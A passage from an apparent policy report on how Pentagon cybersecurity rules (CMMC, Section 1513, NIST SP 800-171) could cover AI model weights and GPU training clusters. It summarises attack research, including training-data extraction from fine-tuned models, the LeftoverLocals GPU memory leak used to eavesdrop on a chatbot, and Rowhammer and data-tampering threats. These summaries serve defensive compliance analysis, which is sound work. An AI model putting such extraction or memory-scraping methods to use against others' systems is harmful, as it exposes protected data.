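Section 1513 doesn't exempt unmodified commercial products, so a commercial model is covered once the Pentagon acquires it. But the section applies only to companies that have their own agreement with the Pentagon. If the Pentagon buys a model through a reseller or cloud company, the developer may have no such agreement, even though it holds the original weights. AGORA's text of the section doesn't mention subcontractors in its definition of a covered company. CMMC's requirements pass down to subcontractors, but the Pentagon would have to write a similar rule for AI. Otherwise, a developer could avoid the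 requirements by selling through another company.

### CMMC's asset categories

Before a Level 2 assessment, a company sorts its assets into five categories. Under the Department of Defense's programme rule, assets include people, data, software and intellectual property as well as hardware.

| Category | What belongs in it | What the assessor checks at Level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| CUI assets | Anything that processes, stores or transmits CUI | All the Level 2 requirements |
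| Security protection assets | Anything that provides security for the assessed systems, such as a log-monitoring service or the network's administrators | The requirements relevant to the security it provides |
| Contractor risk managed assets | Things that could handle CUI but that company policy keeps from doing so | The security plan, with a limited check if something raises doubts |
| Specialized assets | Things that can handle CUI but that the company can't fully secure, such as factory machinery, test equipment and government-furnished equipment | The security plan only |
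| Out-of-scope assets | Things that can't handle CUI, or that the company has separated from it, and that provide no security for it | Nothing |

A company can separate assets physically, so that data moves between them only by hand, or logically, with a firewall or similar barrier that prevents data transfer. A laptop that only shows the screen of a remote computer and sends back keystrokes and mouse movements is also out of scope.

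The rules are stricter at Level 3, where contractor risk managed assets count as CUI assets and specialized assets must also meet the requirements. An AI company that relied on policy alone to keep CUI out of its research cluster could pass Level 2 with little scrutiny of the cluster, but assessors would examine the cluster in full if it fell within the company's Level 3 scope.

An AI system has parts that don't appear among the examples in the Pentagon's guidance. They would probably fall into the categories as follows.

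| Part of an AI system | Likely treatment under CMMC |
|---|---|
| Raw training data | CUI asset if any of it is CUI; out of scope if it is public or purchased data on separate systems |
| Checkpoints, the copies of the weights saved during training | CUI assets if weights trained on CUI count as CUI; otherwise treated like any other company file |
| Logs | Security logs count as security protection data; logs of prompts and answers are CUI if users typed CUI into the model |
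| Evaluation sets, the questions used to test a model | CUI if taken from CUI; usually outside the scheme if public or written by the company for itself |
| Notebooks, which mix code with its saved output | CUI assets if an output shows a CUI record; otherwise often contractor risk managed assets |
| Accelerators, the specialised chips that do the training | CUI assets if they process CUI |

Specialized assets are equipment that a company can't fully secure, and the Level 2 assessor only reads about them in the security plan. A company might prefer that treatment for its accelerators, but it would struggle to justify the classification for a rack of ordinary GPU servers. Servers that the Pentagon owned and lent to the company would qualify, as government-furnished equipment. That term doesn't cover a model supplied by the Pentagon, because the Department of Defense's *CMMC Scoping Guide Level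 2* (2024) excludes software and intellectual property from it.

Notebooks will probably cause the most trouble. If a researcher displays a few rows of training data in one, saves it and emails it to a colleague, the colleague's laptop then holds CUI.

### Whether training on CUI makes a model CUI

The treatment of checkpoints depends on whether a model trained on CUI is itself CUI. If it is, every machine that loads the model becomes a CUI asset.

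The definitions in the 2016 CUI rule are broad enough that they may cover model weights, although the rule was not written with weights in mind. Re-using CUI includes incorporating, restating or paraphrasing it in a new document. A "document" can be a data compilation from which someone can obtain information, and the term includes materials used in data processing. If someone can extract the dimensions of a controlled part from a model, the weights fit that wording fairly well. The opposing argument is that training adjusts the weights slightly in response to each of thousands of records, so the resulting numbers do not contain any particular record.

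Copyright courts face a similar dispute. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper et al., 2026) describes a German ruling, now under appeal, that material memorised in a model can be an infringing copy even before anyone prompts the model to reproduce it. The two US judgments the paper discusses focused on training and outputs, and found that training can be fair use. Copyright law doesn't determine what is CUI, but whether anyone can recover the original material matters a great deal in both fields.

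Researchers test this by extraction, prompting a model to reproduce its training data. One experiment in *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (2025) resembles what a small contractor might do. The researchers fine-tuned two small open-weight models, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen-2.5-1.5B, on emails from the former energy company Enron, including 2,000 messages that contained phone numbers. They used LoRA, a method that needs relatively little computing power because it leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added weights, often called an adapter. They then gave each model the text that came before a phone number and checked whether it completed the number exactly.

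The Llama model completed 33.5 per cent of the numbers that had appeared once in the training data, and the Qwen model completed 44.8 per cent. For numbers that had appeared five times, the rates were 73.6 and 94.4 per cent. The models assigned higher probabilities to correct completions than to wrong ones about nine times in ten, so an attacker who didn't know the answers could often tell which completions were correct.

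Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026) extracted much less fine-tuning data when it was repeated only a few times, as they report in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*. They planted 800 email addresses and phone numbers in the fine-tuning data of four models with one to two billion parameters, and repeated each between 1 and 50 times. With LLaMA-3.2-1B, they recovered 16.4 per cent of the items that appeared five times, 64.4 per cent at ten and 94.7 per cent at twenty. With Gemma-3-1B, they recovered almost nothing at ten repetitions and 61.7 per cent at fifty.

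Both experiments used the same Llama model and LoRA, but the rates at five repetitions were 73.6 and 16.4 per cent. The training data and settings differed, and the models may already have been trained on some of the Enron numbers, since those emails have been public for years. The Pentagon therefore couldn't safely adopt a rule such as "a model is not CUI if no record appeared more than five times".

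Earlier exposure probably doesn't explain the whole Enron result. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling* (2026) describes fine-tuning LLaDA-8B, a model that fills gaps in text instead of writing from left to right, on the same collection of emails. The paper's four extraction methods had near-zero precision before fine-tuning and between 18 and 35 per cent after five passes through the data.

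By contrast, *Leaner Training, Lower Leakage* (2025) found models fine-tuned with LoRA highly resistant to extraction. But its attack followed earlier work in starting from an almost empty prompt and collecting whatever the model produced, whereas the prompts in the phone-number experiments included the text just before the secret. The finding is therefore reassuring about accidental disclosure to ordinary users, but less so about a spy who already has part of a drawing package and wants the rest.

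Contractors will often use larger models than these, and larger models tend to memorise more. *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* reports exact recovery rates of 19.8 per cent for a model with 125 million parameters and 70.6 per cent for one with 6 billion, on passages chosen to be fairly easy to extract. Ahmed and colleagues recovered long stretches of well-known books from commercial models despite the models' safeguards, though most attempts recovered no more than a tenth of a book.

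If a company runs extraction tests on its own model, a clean result is weak evidence that the model contains no CUI. The usual test, described in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026), supplies 50 tokens (short pieces of text) and checks whether the model produces the next 50 exactly. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) found that exact matching undercounts extraction at least tenfold, because models often reproduce the substance of their training data in other words. A paraphrase of CUI is still CUI, so an exact-match test would miss much of the CUI that a model can reproduce. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026) explains that fine-tuning can also bring out text a model memorised in earlier training, so someone who steals the weights could fine-tune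 the model and recover text that the company's tests missed.

Differential privacy offers stronger protection. It limits the influence of each training example and adds random noise during training. Noor and colleagues used it and recovered none of the planted items in 9,600 attempts. However, accuracy on a test of whether one sentence follows from another fell from 79 to 47 per cent for LLaMA-3.2-1B, and from 87 to 74 per cent for Gemma-2-2B. Guessing would score about 33 per cent. Many contractors would have little use for a model that had lost this much accuracy.

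All of these experiments used text rather than engineering drawings. But the part numbers and tolerances on a drawing are short strings, like phone numbers, and they recur across revisions of the same part.

The evidence supports a presumption that a model fine-tuned on CUI is also CUI. The agency responsible for the information could lift the marking if the training method and demanding tests justified it. If a company uses LoRA, the marking could apply to the adapter and any copy of the model that includes it, but not to the original open-weight model. This presumption would over-protect some models that memorised no CUI, but a company that wrongly assumed its model had memorised none might not discover the mistake until the model had left its control.

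### A worked example

Suppose a manufacturer with 60 employees holds CUI drawings under a Pentagon contract. It downloads an open-weight model, rents GPUs in a commercial cloud and fine-tunes the model to answer questions about materials and tolerances. Ten engineers work on the project. The table compares the scope under CMMC with the scope under Section 1513 if the Pentagon also acquires the finished model.

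| Item | CMMC as it stands | Section 1513, if the Pentagon acquires the model |
|---|---|---|
| Drawings and the training set made from them | CUI | Covered as development data |
| Downloaded original model | Not CUI | Covered as part of the acquired system, but secrecy is pointless because the file is public |
| Fine-tuned weights and checkpoints | CUI under the presumption above | Covered |
| Training code and evaluation software | Not CUI unless they contain it or qualify as technical information created for the Pentagon | Covered |
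| Rented GPU cloud | Processes CUI, so must meet federal cloud security requirements | Covered as a company only if it has its own agreement with the Pentagon |
| The ten engineers' workstations | CUI assets, unless they only display a remote desktop | Not named in the law; the framework would have to decide |
| Payroll network | Out of scope if separated | Not covered |
| Developer of the original model | Not covered | Not covered without its own agreement |

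Under CMMC, the manufacturer's login server and security monitoring are security protection assets. Other office laptops on the same network are contractor risk managed assets if policy forbids CUI on them. The manufacturer's own equipment that connects to the cloud is also in scope. If the manufacturer rented its machines from an outside firm that doesn't count as a cloud provider, the manufacturer's assessment would cover that firm's services.

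The manufacturer can rent more GPUs within the same boundary, under its existing security plan, without a new assessment. Moving the training to a second cloud would probably change the boundary enough to need one. The manufacturer assesses itself while the third-party phase is suspended. National Law Review's *Department of Defense Suspends CMMC Phase II Implementation* (2026) explains that programme offices may not require an outside certificate during the suspension, although the Department of Defense still carries out selected government-led assessments.

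If a manufacturer keeps an AI model for its own engineers and sells the Pentagon only metal parts, the Pentagon acquires no AI. Section 1513 then does not apply, even if the model contains details of military equipment, but CMMC still does. If the company instead trained a model entirely on public data and sold it to the Pentagon, Section 1513 would cover the weights, while CMMC might cover little more than the contract paperwork.

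### Three ways to extend coverage

The Pentagon could close the gap by marking weights as CUI, creating a new category of protected AI assets, or listing the protected assets in each contract.

Marking weights as CUI would require the fewest new rules, because the 110 requirements and the duty to report incidents already apply to CUI. The present rules come close to implying this marking for a model fine-tuned on CUI. The definition of CUI makes it harder for a commercial model. A copy of the weights delivered to the Pentagon could arguably qualify, because the government possesses it and Section 1513 could serve as the law that requires protection. But the developer's original did not come from the government, so it remains excluded. The Pentagon could therefore have a marked copy on its own well-guarded network while an identical copy on the developer's servers was unmarked.

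Marking would also bring AI into a system in which it is already hard to identify what needs protection. In comments to the Pentagon's task force on CMMC reform, the Office of Advocacy, an independent office within the Small Business Administration, said the concern small businesses raised most often was uncertainty about CUI. It said contractors who can't tell what is CUI generally put all of the information inside the systems they must secure. Federal News Network quotes a lawyer who has seen Pentagon officials put CUI markings in the headers or footers of their emails regardless of the contents. Another lawyer pointed out that a contractor may receive almost no marked CUI and still create some during the work. The Alliance for Digital Innovation, a coalition of technology companies, said prime contractors impose Level 2 on every subcontractor, including machine shops that never handle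 CUI.

Small contractors made similar complaints to a House subcommittee on 18 November. MeriTalk reports testimony that companies secure entire data packages when only a small part needs protection. Allison Giddens, co-owner of the manufacturer Win-Tech, said that drawings "can't be neatly separated or redacted" without losing critical details. Lyndon Lattie, who heads the five-person company SmartCert, said the task force had concluded that clearer marking could do the most to reduce the number of companies facing CMMC's costs.

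These witnesses and trade groups would benefit from lighter rules, but the Pentagon's inspector general also reported this year on the department's failure to mark CUI properly. SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026) lists inconsistent marking among the problems the Pentagon is considering as it reviews more than 1,100 contractor responses.

Weights would make the problem worse, because CUI is harder to separate from them than from a set of drawings. A company can't reliably remove CUI from a trained model, so a few controlled files in the training data could bring the whole model into scope, along with every server that runs it. Officials unsure what a model was trained on would be tempted to mark it anyway. Under the CUI rule, marking information that doesn't qualify is misuse, but over-marking has continued.

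A new category could cover privately owned weights directly. The Pentagon could use Section 1513's definition to decide what the category contains, and divide it into tiers according to the harm that theft or tampering would cause. The CUI rule forbids agencies to impose their own controls on unclassified information, but it doesn't override requirements in a statute, so Section 1513 probably gives the Pentagon enough authority. But the government created the CUI programme to replace a patchwork of agency markings, and a new category would start to bring that patchwork back. Companies that handled both CUI and protected AI would have to keep two inventories and draw two boundaries, often around the same machines.

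Under the contract approach, the contract would list the covered assets, so nobody would have to mark them. The list might include the delivered weights, every checkpoint from the same training run, and the systems that store them. This fits Section 1513's instruction to tailor requirements to what each company does. It would also make the Pentagon settle the scope before a company bids. The Office of Advocacy similarly wants the Pentagon to identify the expected CUI, data flows and systems before it imposes CMMC.

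The weakness of this approach is that it relies on contracting officers. The Professional Services Council, which represents government contractors, already sees "significant variation" in how they decide to require CMMC certification. A developer with five contracts could face five different boundaries around the same weights. The duties might also lapse when a contract ended, even though the weights would still be just as useful to a thief.

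A standard contract clause would solve much of this. It could use Section 1513's definition as a fixed list and let contracting officers choose only the items that match the company's work. It could also require sellers to obtain the same commitments from the original developer, and keep the duties in force while the Pentagon uses the model. The Pentagon would then need CUI marking only for models trained on CUI. Sellers of open-weight models would need an exception, since they often have no relationship with the developer and the weights are already public.

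## Applying the existing 110 requirements to AI training systems

If a contractor trains a model on CUI using its own machines, those machines must meet the same 110 requirements of CMMC Level 2 as an office network that handles CUI. But a training cluster works quite differently. It consists of racks of servers filled with accelerators, usually GPUs. Researchers log in to an entry server, a program called a scheduler assigns their jobs to free machines, and the machines exchange data at very high speed for days or weeks.

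NIST has written guidance for such clusters, though not for CMMC. In May 2026, Guo, Licata and colleagues (2026) published the final version of NIST's overlay for high-performance computing. A control overlay adds to and changes a general control catalogue to suit one kind of system. This one tailors 60 controls from SP 800-53, the large federal catalogue from which NIST drew much of SP 800-171. *High-Performance Computing (HPC) Security Overlay* (Guo, Licata and colleagues, 2025), the draft version, explains the reasoning for each control. CMMC assessors don't have to follow the overlay, but staff from the Pentagon's supercomputing programme helped write it, so a contractor could cite it with some confidence.

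*AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a NIST draft from July, reports a lack of established standards and best practices for AI data centre security.

### Sorting the requirements

The numbers in the table come from NIST SP 800-171 Revision 2, *Protecting Controlled Unclassified Information in Nonfederal Systems and Organizations* (2020).

| Family | Carry over unchanged | Need reinterpretation | Hard to meet on current equipment |
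|---|---|---|---|
| Access control | 3.1.1, 3.1.4, 3.1.6, 3.1.8–3.1.10, 3.1.12–3.1.22 | 3.1.2, 3.1.3, 3.1.5, 3.1.7, 3.1.11 | None |
| Awareness and training | 3.2.1–3.2.3 | None | None |
| Audit and accountability | 3.3.1–3.3.9 | None | None |
| Configuration management | 3.4.4, 3.4.5 | 3.4.1–3.4.3, 3.4.6–3.4.9 | None |
| Identification and authentication | 3.5.1–3.5.11 | None | None |
| Incident response | 3.6.1–3.6.3 | None | None |
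| Maintenance | 3.7.1–3.7.6 | None | None |
| Media protection | 3.8.1–3.8.9 | None | None |
| Personnel security | 3.9.1, 3.9.2 | None | None |
| Physical protection | 3.10.1–3.10.6 | None | None |
| Risk assessment | 3.11.1 | 3.11.2, 3.11.3 | None |
| Security assessment | 3.12.1–3.12.4 | None | None |
| System and communications protection | 3.13.1–3.13.3, 3.13.5, 3.13.7, 3.13.10, 3.13.12–3.13.14, 3.13.16 | 3.13.6, 3.13.9 | 3.13.4, 3.13.8, 3.13.11, 3.13.15 |
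| System and information integrity | 3.14.3, 3.14.4, 3.14.7 | 3.14.1, 3.14.2, 3.14.5, 3.14.6 | None |

On this sorting, 86 requirements carry over, 20 need reinterpretation and 4 are hard to meet. Some cases are borderline, so another reader might sort a few differently. Still, most of Level 2 concerns people, buildings, accounts and paperwork, which don't change much when a company buys GPUs.

Of the 20 requirements that need reinterpretation, 13 are worth 3 or 5 points under the weights in eCFR, so a company can't postpone them. If an assessor interprets one of those 13 more strictly than the company did, the company may lose even conditional status.

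### Login, logs and visitors

Multi-factor login (3.5.3) works on a cluster much as it does elsewhere, because users normally log in through a few entry servers. Guo and colleagues would require it on those servers, then let users move between machines inside the cluster without repeating it. A user who switches to a different identity, such as an administrator's account, would have to authenticate again. A company that adopts this arrangement should describe it in its security plan, since a strict assessor could treat each move between machines as a new login.

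The audit logging requirements (3.3.1 to 3.3.9) also apply, but the volume of logs is much greater. A job that runs on 500 machines can record the same event 500 times. The draft overlay lets operators remove duplicates and suggests logging the management servers in most detail, followed by the entry servers. It warns that cutting records of administrators' actions may be riskier than cutting other logs. Some clusters use machines with no disks, which can't store their own records if the central log server fails. Requirement 3.3.4, which calls for an alert when logging fails, is therefore more urgent than in an office.

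Physical rules such as escorting visitors (3.10.3) and supervising maintenance staff (3.7.6) keep their ordinary meaning. They may take more work in large AI data centres, where Guo and Tomlinson report that hardware fails daily and sometimes hourly, because each repair may bring in a technician. Some repairs happen remotely through a baseboard management controller, a small separate processor that lets an administrator restart and reconfigure a server whatever its operating system is doing. If an outside vendor can reach these controllers over the internet, 3.7.5 requires multi-factor login and requires the connection to be closed when the work is done.

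### Researchers who run their own code

Least privilege (3.1.5) means giving each user only the access their job needs. In an office, that usually means particular folders and approved applications. On a cluster, the user may need to run a program they wrote that morning, which nobody has reviewed and probably contains mistakes.

Prout, Reuther and colleagues (2024), in *HPC with Enhanced User Separation*, describe how MIT Lincoln Laboratory handles this on its own supercomputers. They considered making users' code safer through training and better software libraries, and judged it unattainable because there is too much software and too many new users. Instead, the laboratory restricts what any program can reach:

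- The scheduler gives whole servers to one user at a time, and users can log in only to servers where they have a job running.
- Users can't see each other's programs or queued jobs.
- They can share files only through approved project groups, whose leaders decide who joins.
- A program can open a network connection only to another program that belongs to the same user or an approved group.

This is a sensible way to interpret 3.1.2 and 3.1.5 for a training cluster. The company limits the data and machines that a researcher's code can reach, without trying to list every function the code may perform. This approach also helps with 3.13.6, which requires a company to block network traffic by default. An ordinary firewall permits named services, so it has no sound basis for allowing or blocking a program that nobody has seen before, whereas Lincoln Laboratory's firewall only has to check who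 owns the program.

In 2020, developers announced a flaw in Slurm, a widely used scheduler, but the laboratory's systems were already protected because they hid users' programs from each other. These measures protect researchers from each other and from outsiders who take over an account, but they do little to stop a researcher with legitimate access to CUI from stealing it.

Ordinary users must also run their code without administrator rights (3.1.7). Prout and colleagues note that the Pentagon's security rules already deny those rights to general users of its supercomputers. This affects the use of containers, which package a program with the libraries it needs, because common container systems such as Docker are designed for users with administrator rights. The laboratory uses Apptainer, which doesn't need those rights on the cluster, and has users build their containers on their own computers.

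### Controlling drivers, containers and notebooks

Under requirements 3.4.1 to 3.4.3, a company must keep an approved configuration for its systems, enforce its settings and approve changes. This works well for drivers, firmware, operating systems and the scheduler, which administrators install. But research would stop if every edit to a training script counted as a system change and needed approval.

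Guo and colleagues distinguish software that everyone on the system can use from software that a user installs for themselves and a few collaborators. The company could put the first kind under full change control and let researchers manage the second in their own directories, without special privileges. User software would stay off the management and storage servers. A notebook would then count as a user's file, and the company would control the server that runs it.

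Containers fall between the two, since a researcher can bring in an almost complete operating environment in one file. Prout and colleagues report that containers often hold outdated code with known vulnerabilities and that, after a few years, old ones accumulate in shared storage. A contractor could scan each container on arrival, record its cryptographic hash and delete containers that have gone unused for some months. If researchers build containers on their own laptops, the contractor should keep CUI out of the build, because otherwise the laptops become CUI assets.

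Requirement 3.4.8, worth 5 points, is easier to meet than it looks because a company can either block software on a prohibited list or allow only software on an approved list. The draft overlay says an approved list may be impractical where users write their own programs, because administrators would have to update it continuously. A company can use the prohibited list for research machines and the approved list for the management servers, where the software rarely changes.

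Scanning creates a more direct conflict. Requirement 3.14.5 calls for periodic malware scans, is worth 3 points and can't go into a plan of action. Yet Guo and colleagues say periodic scans of large file systems are often infeasible, and prefer to monitor programs as they run and to scan data on users' computers before it reaches the cluster. The company can reduce the work by scanning shared storage once instead of from every machine, and by setting a realistic interval in its security plan, but it can't use the overlay to justify dropping the periodic scan. Vulnerability scans (3.11.2) are easier because, under the overlay, one scan may be enough for a group of identical machines.

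### Patching during a long training run

Requirement 3.14.1 is to identify, report and correct system flaws in a timely manner. The assessment objectives let the company specify what counts as timely, but it then has to meet its own deadlines. A company that promises to install critical patches within 14 days will have trouble meeting that deadline if a patch is released the day it starts a six-week training run.

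The draft overlay says that long jobs may outlast the patch window and need "special handling", but it doesn't explain what that should be. One answer is to pause the run at a checkpoint, install the patch and continue. Operators already need to be able to stop and resume runs because, as Guo and Tomlinson point out, the failure of one machine can halt weeks of training. Sometimes operators can instead update a few machines at a time while the others keep working.

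So a company can't very convincingly argue that it is unable to interrupt a run. It has better reasons to be careful about what a patch does, since a new driver may alter performance or numerical results, and few companies can afford a test cluster as large as the real one. Patches for Spectre and Meltdown, two processor flaws disclosed in 2018, cut performance by 15 to 40 per cent according to Prout and colleagues, and some operators chose to run without the protection. However, Guo and Tomlinson report that the time between the disclosure of a flaw and its first known exploitation has fallen sharply since 2018, so a patch window long enough to suit every training run would leave the cluster exposed for too long.

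CMMC allows for temporary deficiencies, so a four-day delay in patching until the next checkpoint should pass if the organization records the decision and a date in writing. An organization that does not update its drivers for a year, to avoid interrupting researchers, loses 5 points.

### Encrypting traffic between accelerators

Large models don't fit on one accelerator, so a cluster divides the work. At each training step, the accelerators exchange parts of the calculation and the adjustments to the weights. For example, NVLink connects accelerators in the same rack, and InfiniBand connects racks (Guo and Tomlinson). Much of this traffic uses remote direct memory access, in which one machine reads or writes another's memory with very little involvement from the processor or operating system.

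This traffic is difficult to encrypt because it is designed to bypass the software that normally does the encryption. The usual implementations of the Message Passing Interface, a common standard for exchanging data between machines, neither encrypt messages nor check the identity of the other machine. Prout and colleagues considered IPsec, a standard way to encrypt network traffic, and found that it adds significant overhead and prevents much of the specialised network hardware from working as intended. Semiconductor Engineering's *Confidential Computing To Secure AI Workloads* says that decrypting in the main processor before the data reaches the accelerator also adds delay and exposes the data too early, and advises designers to assume that attackers can observe these connections.

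If the model trains on CUI, the traffic contains CUI or numbers derived from it. At Level 2, requirement 3.13.8 calls for encryption in transit unless alternative physical safeguards protect the information. A company could therefore leave links unencrypted inside a locked room with controlled entry and no outside access to the cables. Guo and colleagues similarly accept that encrypting internal traffic may not be practical at present, and they suggest private networks that outsiders can't route traffic to. But a private network is a logical barrier, so on its own it might not satisfy an assessor looking for a physical one.

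The exception becomes much weaker when traffic leaves the building. Some developers now train a single model across several data centres. Guo and Tomlinson cite Microsoft's sites, which are connected by dedicated fibre-optic cables. A company can't physically secure hundreds of kilometres of cable, so it needs to encrypt those links, but there are far fewer of them than connections between accelerators.

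Where a company relies on encryption to protect CUI, 3.13.11 requires a product with FIPS validation. Some newer accelerators can encrypt the traffic between them, but the company loses 3 points unless it also has a certificate for the specific cryptographic module and version. Perversely, a strict assessor could deduct points from a company that encrypted its internal links with an unvalidated product, but none from a company that left its links unencrypted behind a locked door.

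Requirement 3.13.15, on the authenticity of communications sessions, may be more costly. It is worth 5 points and can't be postponed, and the usual message-passing software does not authenticate the machines at either end. The draft overlay adds no special guidance on the matching control in SP 800-53. Lincoln Laboratory's firewall checks that an approved user owns both programs when they connect, which achieves much of the requirement's purpose, but it misses connections set up directly through InfiniBand's connection manager. A company would probably have to block that method, give the whole network to one project at a time, or ask the Pentagon's chief information officer to accept another measure as equally effective.

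### Data left in accelerator memory

Requirement 3.13.4 is to prevent information from passing between users through shared resources. NIST's explanation, reproduced in STIG Viewer's *NIST 800-171 v2*, covers registers, cache and main memory that the system has reassigned from one user to another. The requirement applies even if the leftover information is encrypted, according to the version in Truyo's *SC.L2-3.13.4*.

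On an ordinary computer, the operating system clears memory before giving it to a different user's program. An accelerator has no built-in way to detect that its user has changed. Prout and colleagues explain that the previous user's data stays in the GPU's memory and registers unless something else removes it. Lincoln Laboratory runs the vendor's clearing steps from a script at the end of each job. Guo and colleagues recommend that operators clear accelerator data before the next user gets the device.

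In *LeftoverLocals*, Sorensen and Khlaaf (2024) tested whether one GPU program can read data that another left in local memory, a small, fast area used as scratch space, when that memory isn't cleared. One program filled the area with a known value, and a second, run by a different user or in a different container, copied whatever it found there. On various GPUs from AMD, Apple and Qualcomm, the second program could read what the first had left.

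They then used the flaw to eavesdrop on a chatbot. On an AMD Radeon RX 7900 XT running a model with 7 billion parameters, the attacker could collect about 5.5 megabytes each time the GPU ran a program, or 181 megabytes per query. The attacker used fragments of this data to identify which open-weight model the victim was running. The attacker then only had to capture the input to the model's final layer and repeat the last calculation with the public weights to recover the answer with high accuracy. The code that read the memory was fewer than ten lines long and needed no special privileges. The GPU didn't log the access, so a contractor with excellent audit records could miss it.

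The demonstration is limited evidence about training clusters. It used a consumer graphics card and a chatbot, the attacker had to share the GPU with the victim, and the method could not copy all the weights of even the final layer. But local memory also holds pieces of inputs and weights during training, so a second project on the same accelerator might recover pieces of CUI this way, although the experiment did not test this.

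NVIDIA, whose accelerators dominate AI training, told Sorensen and Khlaaf that its devices were not affected. CERT/CC, which coordinates vulnerability disclosure, records that tests found no such leak on them. Earlier researchers had found leaks between programs on NVIDIA GPUs, which may be why the company had already dealt with the problem. This is reassuring about one area of memory, but in 2026 Guo and Tomlinson still list poorly cleared video memory, the accelerator's much larger main store, as a threat on shared hardware.

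AMD responded with a new operating mode that, according to its *GPU Memory Leaks*, prevents programs from running in parallel on the GPU and clears registers between them. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *AMDGPU Process Isolation*, the driver makes programs take turns and runs a "cleaner shader", a small program that wipes local memory and registers, after each job.

AMD does not turn this protection on by default. Its *Uninitialized GPU Register Access*, a bulletin on a related flaw, says that an administrator must enable the mode and should expect slower performance, especially where many programs would otherwise run together. AMD began releasing the fixes in May 2024. For the Instinct MI210, a data-centre accelerator, protection between virtual machines depends on a firmware update dated June 2025.

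The mode also doesn't rule out other flaws. AMD's *Cross-Process GPU Memory Disclosure* covers a separate failure to clear the GPU's main memory, which developers fixed in version 6.10 of the Linux kernel. AMD (2026) listed another flaw in May, in which GPU firmware did not properly clean up shared registers. An assessor should therefore ask which driver and firmware a cluster runs, whether an administrator has enabled isolation, and whether the clearing script still runs after a job crashes, rather than relying only on the vendor's statement that a fix exists.

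A contractor can avoid much of the problem by giving each accelerator to one project at a time and clearing it between projects. This rules out fractional sharing, in which several users divide an accelerator to keep it busy. For a small company with occasional CUI jobs, some idle hardware is probably acceptable. Semiconductor Engineering suggests encrypting each workload's memory with its own context as a more efficient alternative to wiping everything, on hardware that supports it.

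CMMC deducts only 1 point for failing 3.13.4, which requires preventing unauthorized and unintended information transfer via shared system resources. This deduction is reasonable for office computers, where the operating system provides most of this protection, but it looks too low for a cluster on which several projects share accelerators.

### A cluster that scores 98

Suppose a contractor runs a 200-GPU cluster for two Pentagon projects and meets every requirement except four.

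| What the assessor finds | Requirement | Points lost | Can the company postpone it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Administrators haven't updated the accelerator drivers for a year and have no plan to | 3.14.1 | 5 | No |
| Only remote users and administrators have multi-factor login | 3.5.3 | 3 | No |
| The company encrypts CUI with a product that lacks FIPS validation | 3.13.11 | 3 | Yes |
| Nothing clears GPU memory between the two projects | 3.13.4 | 1 | Yes |

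110 − 5 − 3 − 3 − 1 = 98

That is 89 per cent of the maximum and 10 points above the minimum of 88 for conditional status, but the company still gets no status. Under the section of the rule in CustomsMobile's *Plan of Action and Milestones requirements*, the driver and login gaps are worth too many points to go into a plan of action, and either alone would block the company. The encryption gap is also worth 3 points, but it falls under the exception for unvalidated products.

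Once the company fixes both, its score rises to 106 and it can hold conditional status for up to 180 days. Clearing the memory may take little more than a script and some testing. Encryption could be harder, because the company may have to wait for a manufacturer to get a product validated. If it seemed likely to miss the deadline, the company could replace the product or rearrange the cluster so that physical safeguards protected the traffic.

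The company may postpone fixing the two gaps specific to accelerators, but it is refused certification for ordinary failures that any office could have. If the assessor also found that the cluster's internal connections failed requirement 3.13.15, the company would lose another 5 points, bringing its score down to 93, and would have a third item it couldn't postpone.

Knox Systems, a compliance vendor, notes that the July 2026 suspension left Part 170 unamended. A contractor that assesses itself must therefore still apply the same scoring weights and reach the same answer.

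### Requirements written for confidentiality

Even a perfect score of 110 would leave much of an AI system's security unexamined, because NIST wrote SP 800-171 to protect confidentiality, a purpose that CSF Tools' *NIST Special Publication 800-171* quotes from Revision 2. Security specialists usually distinguish confidentiality (who can read information) from integrity (whether anyone has altered it) and availability (whether authorised users can get it when they need it).

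NIST derived the 110 requirements from the general federal requirements and the SP 800-53 controls for systems of moderate importance. It removed controls that did little for confidentiality, that applied only to federal agencies, or that it expected companies to have anyway. The current version of that moderate baseline has 287 controls, and Guo and colleagues kept all of them in their overlay for clusters. Comparing that baseline with the 110 requirements shows some of what the requirements leave out.

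| Subject in the moderate baseline | Why it matters for training | Nearest requirement at Level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Backup and recovery | Losing checkpoints can waste weeks of computing | 3.8.9, which protects the confidentiality of any backups but doesn't require a company to make them |
| Integrity checks on software and firmware | Someone may have altered a driver or library | 3.14.2, protection against malicious code |
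| Supply-chain risk | Developers rely on outside datasets, models and libraries | None specifically |
| Protection against denial of service | An overload can interrupt training | None specifically |
| Checks on inputs | Malformed data can disrupt a program | None specifically |

The 110 requirements protect integrity indirectly. Access controls keep out people who want to alter data as well as people who want to copy it, and approved configurations make tampering with drivers harder. Level 3 adds signatures for critical software and a supply-chain plan. But Level 2 does not require anyone to check whether a training file or checkpoint has changed.

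Confidentiality is a reasonable priority for an engineering drawing, since the main fear is that a foreign manufacturer will get a copy. But a corrupted AI model can do serious harm even if no one steals it. An employee might alter its training data, and even a cluster with a score of 110 would train on the altered records. Guo and Tomlinson also describe Rowhammer attacks, which disturb stored values by repeatedly accessing nearby memory, and cite research in which such attacks on GPUs substantially reduced a model's accuracy. Defective chips can also spoil a training run without any attacker, because they sometimes produce wrong results without reporting an error.

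Moving CMMC to Revision 3 would not change this aim. COGR's *CUI Overlay*, a copy of NIST's supplement to that revision, describes its controls as protecting the confidentiality of CUI.

Restoring the rest of the moderate baseline would help, but the version for clusters would still leave out the files that most directly determine how a model behaves. Guo and colleagues limit its integrity control to system software, firmware and system information, and exclude information that users manage, which usually includes training data and checkpoints. They also consider regular checks of an entire large file system infeasible. A narrower rule would take less computation. It would require the cluster to record a cryptographic fingerprint when someone approves a dataset or a checkpoint is saved, and to check the file against that fingerprint each time a job loads it.

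## Choosing where the added AI controls come from

The Pentagon can base its AI controls on existing catalogues of security measures. NIST, the Pentagon itself and several outside bodies have published them, and Section 1513 calls for the framework to draw on existing documents where feasible. But none of the catalogues is ready to copy into CMMC. The NIST standards with finished test procedures contain almost nothing specific to AI, while the catalogues written for AI are mostly unfinished or let companies decide which measures apply.

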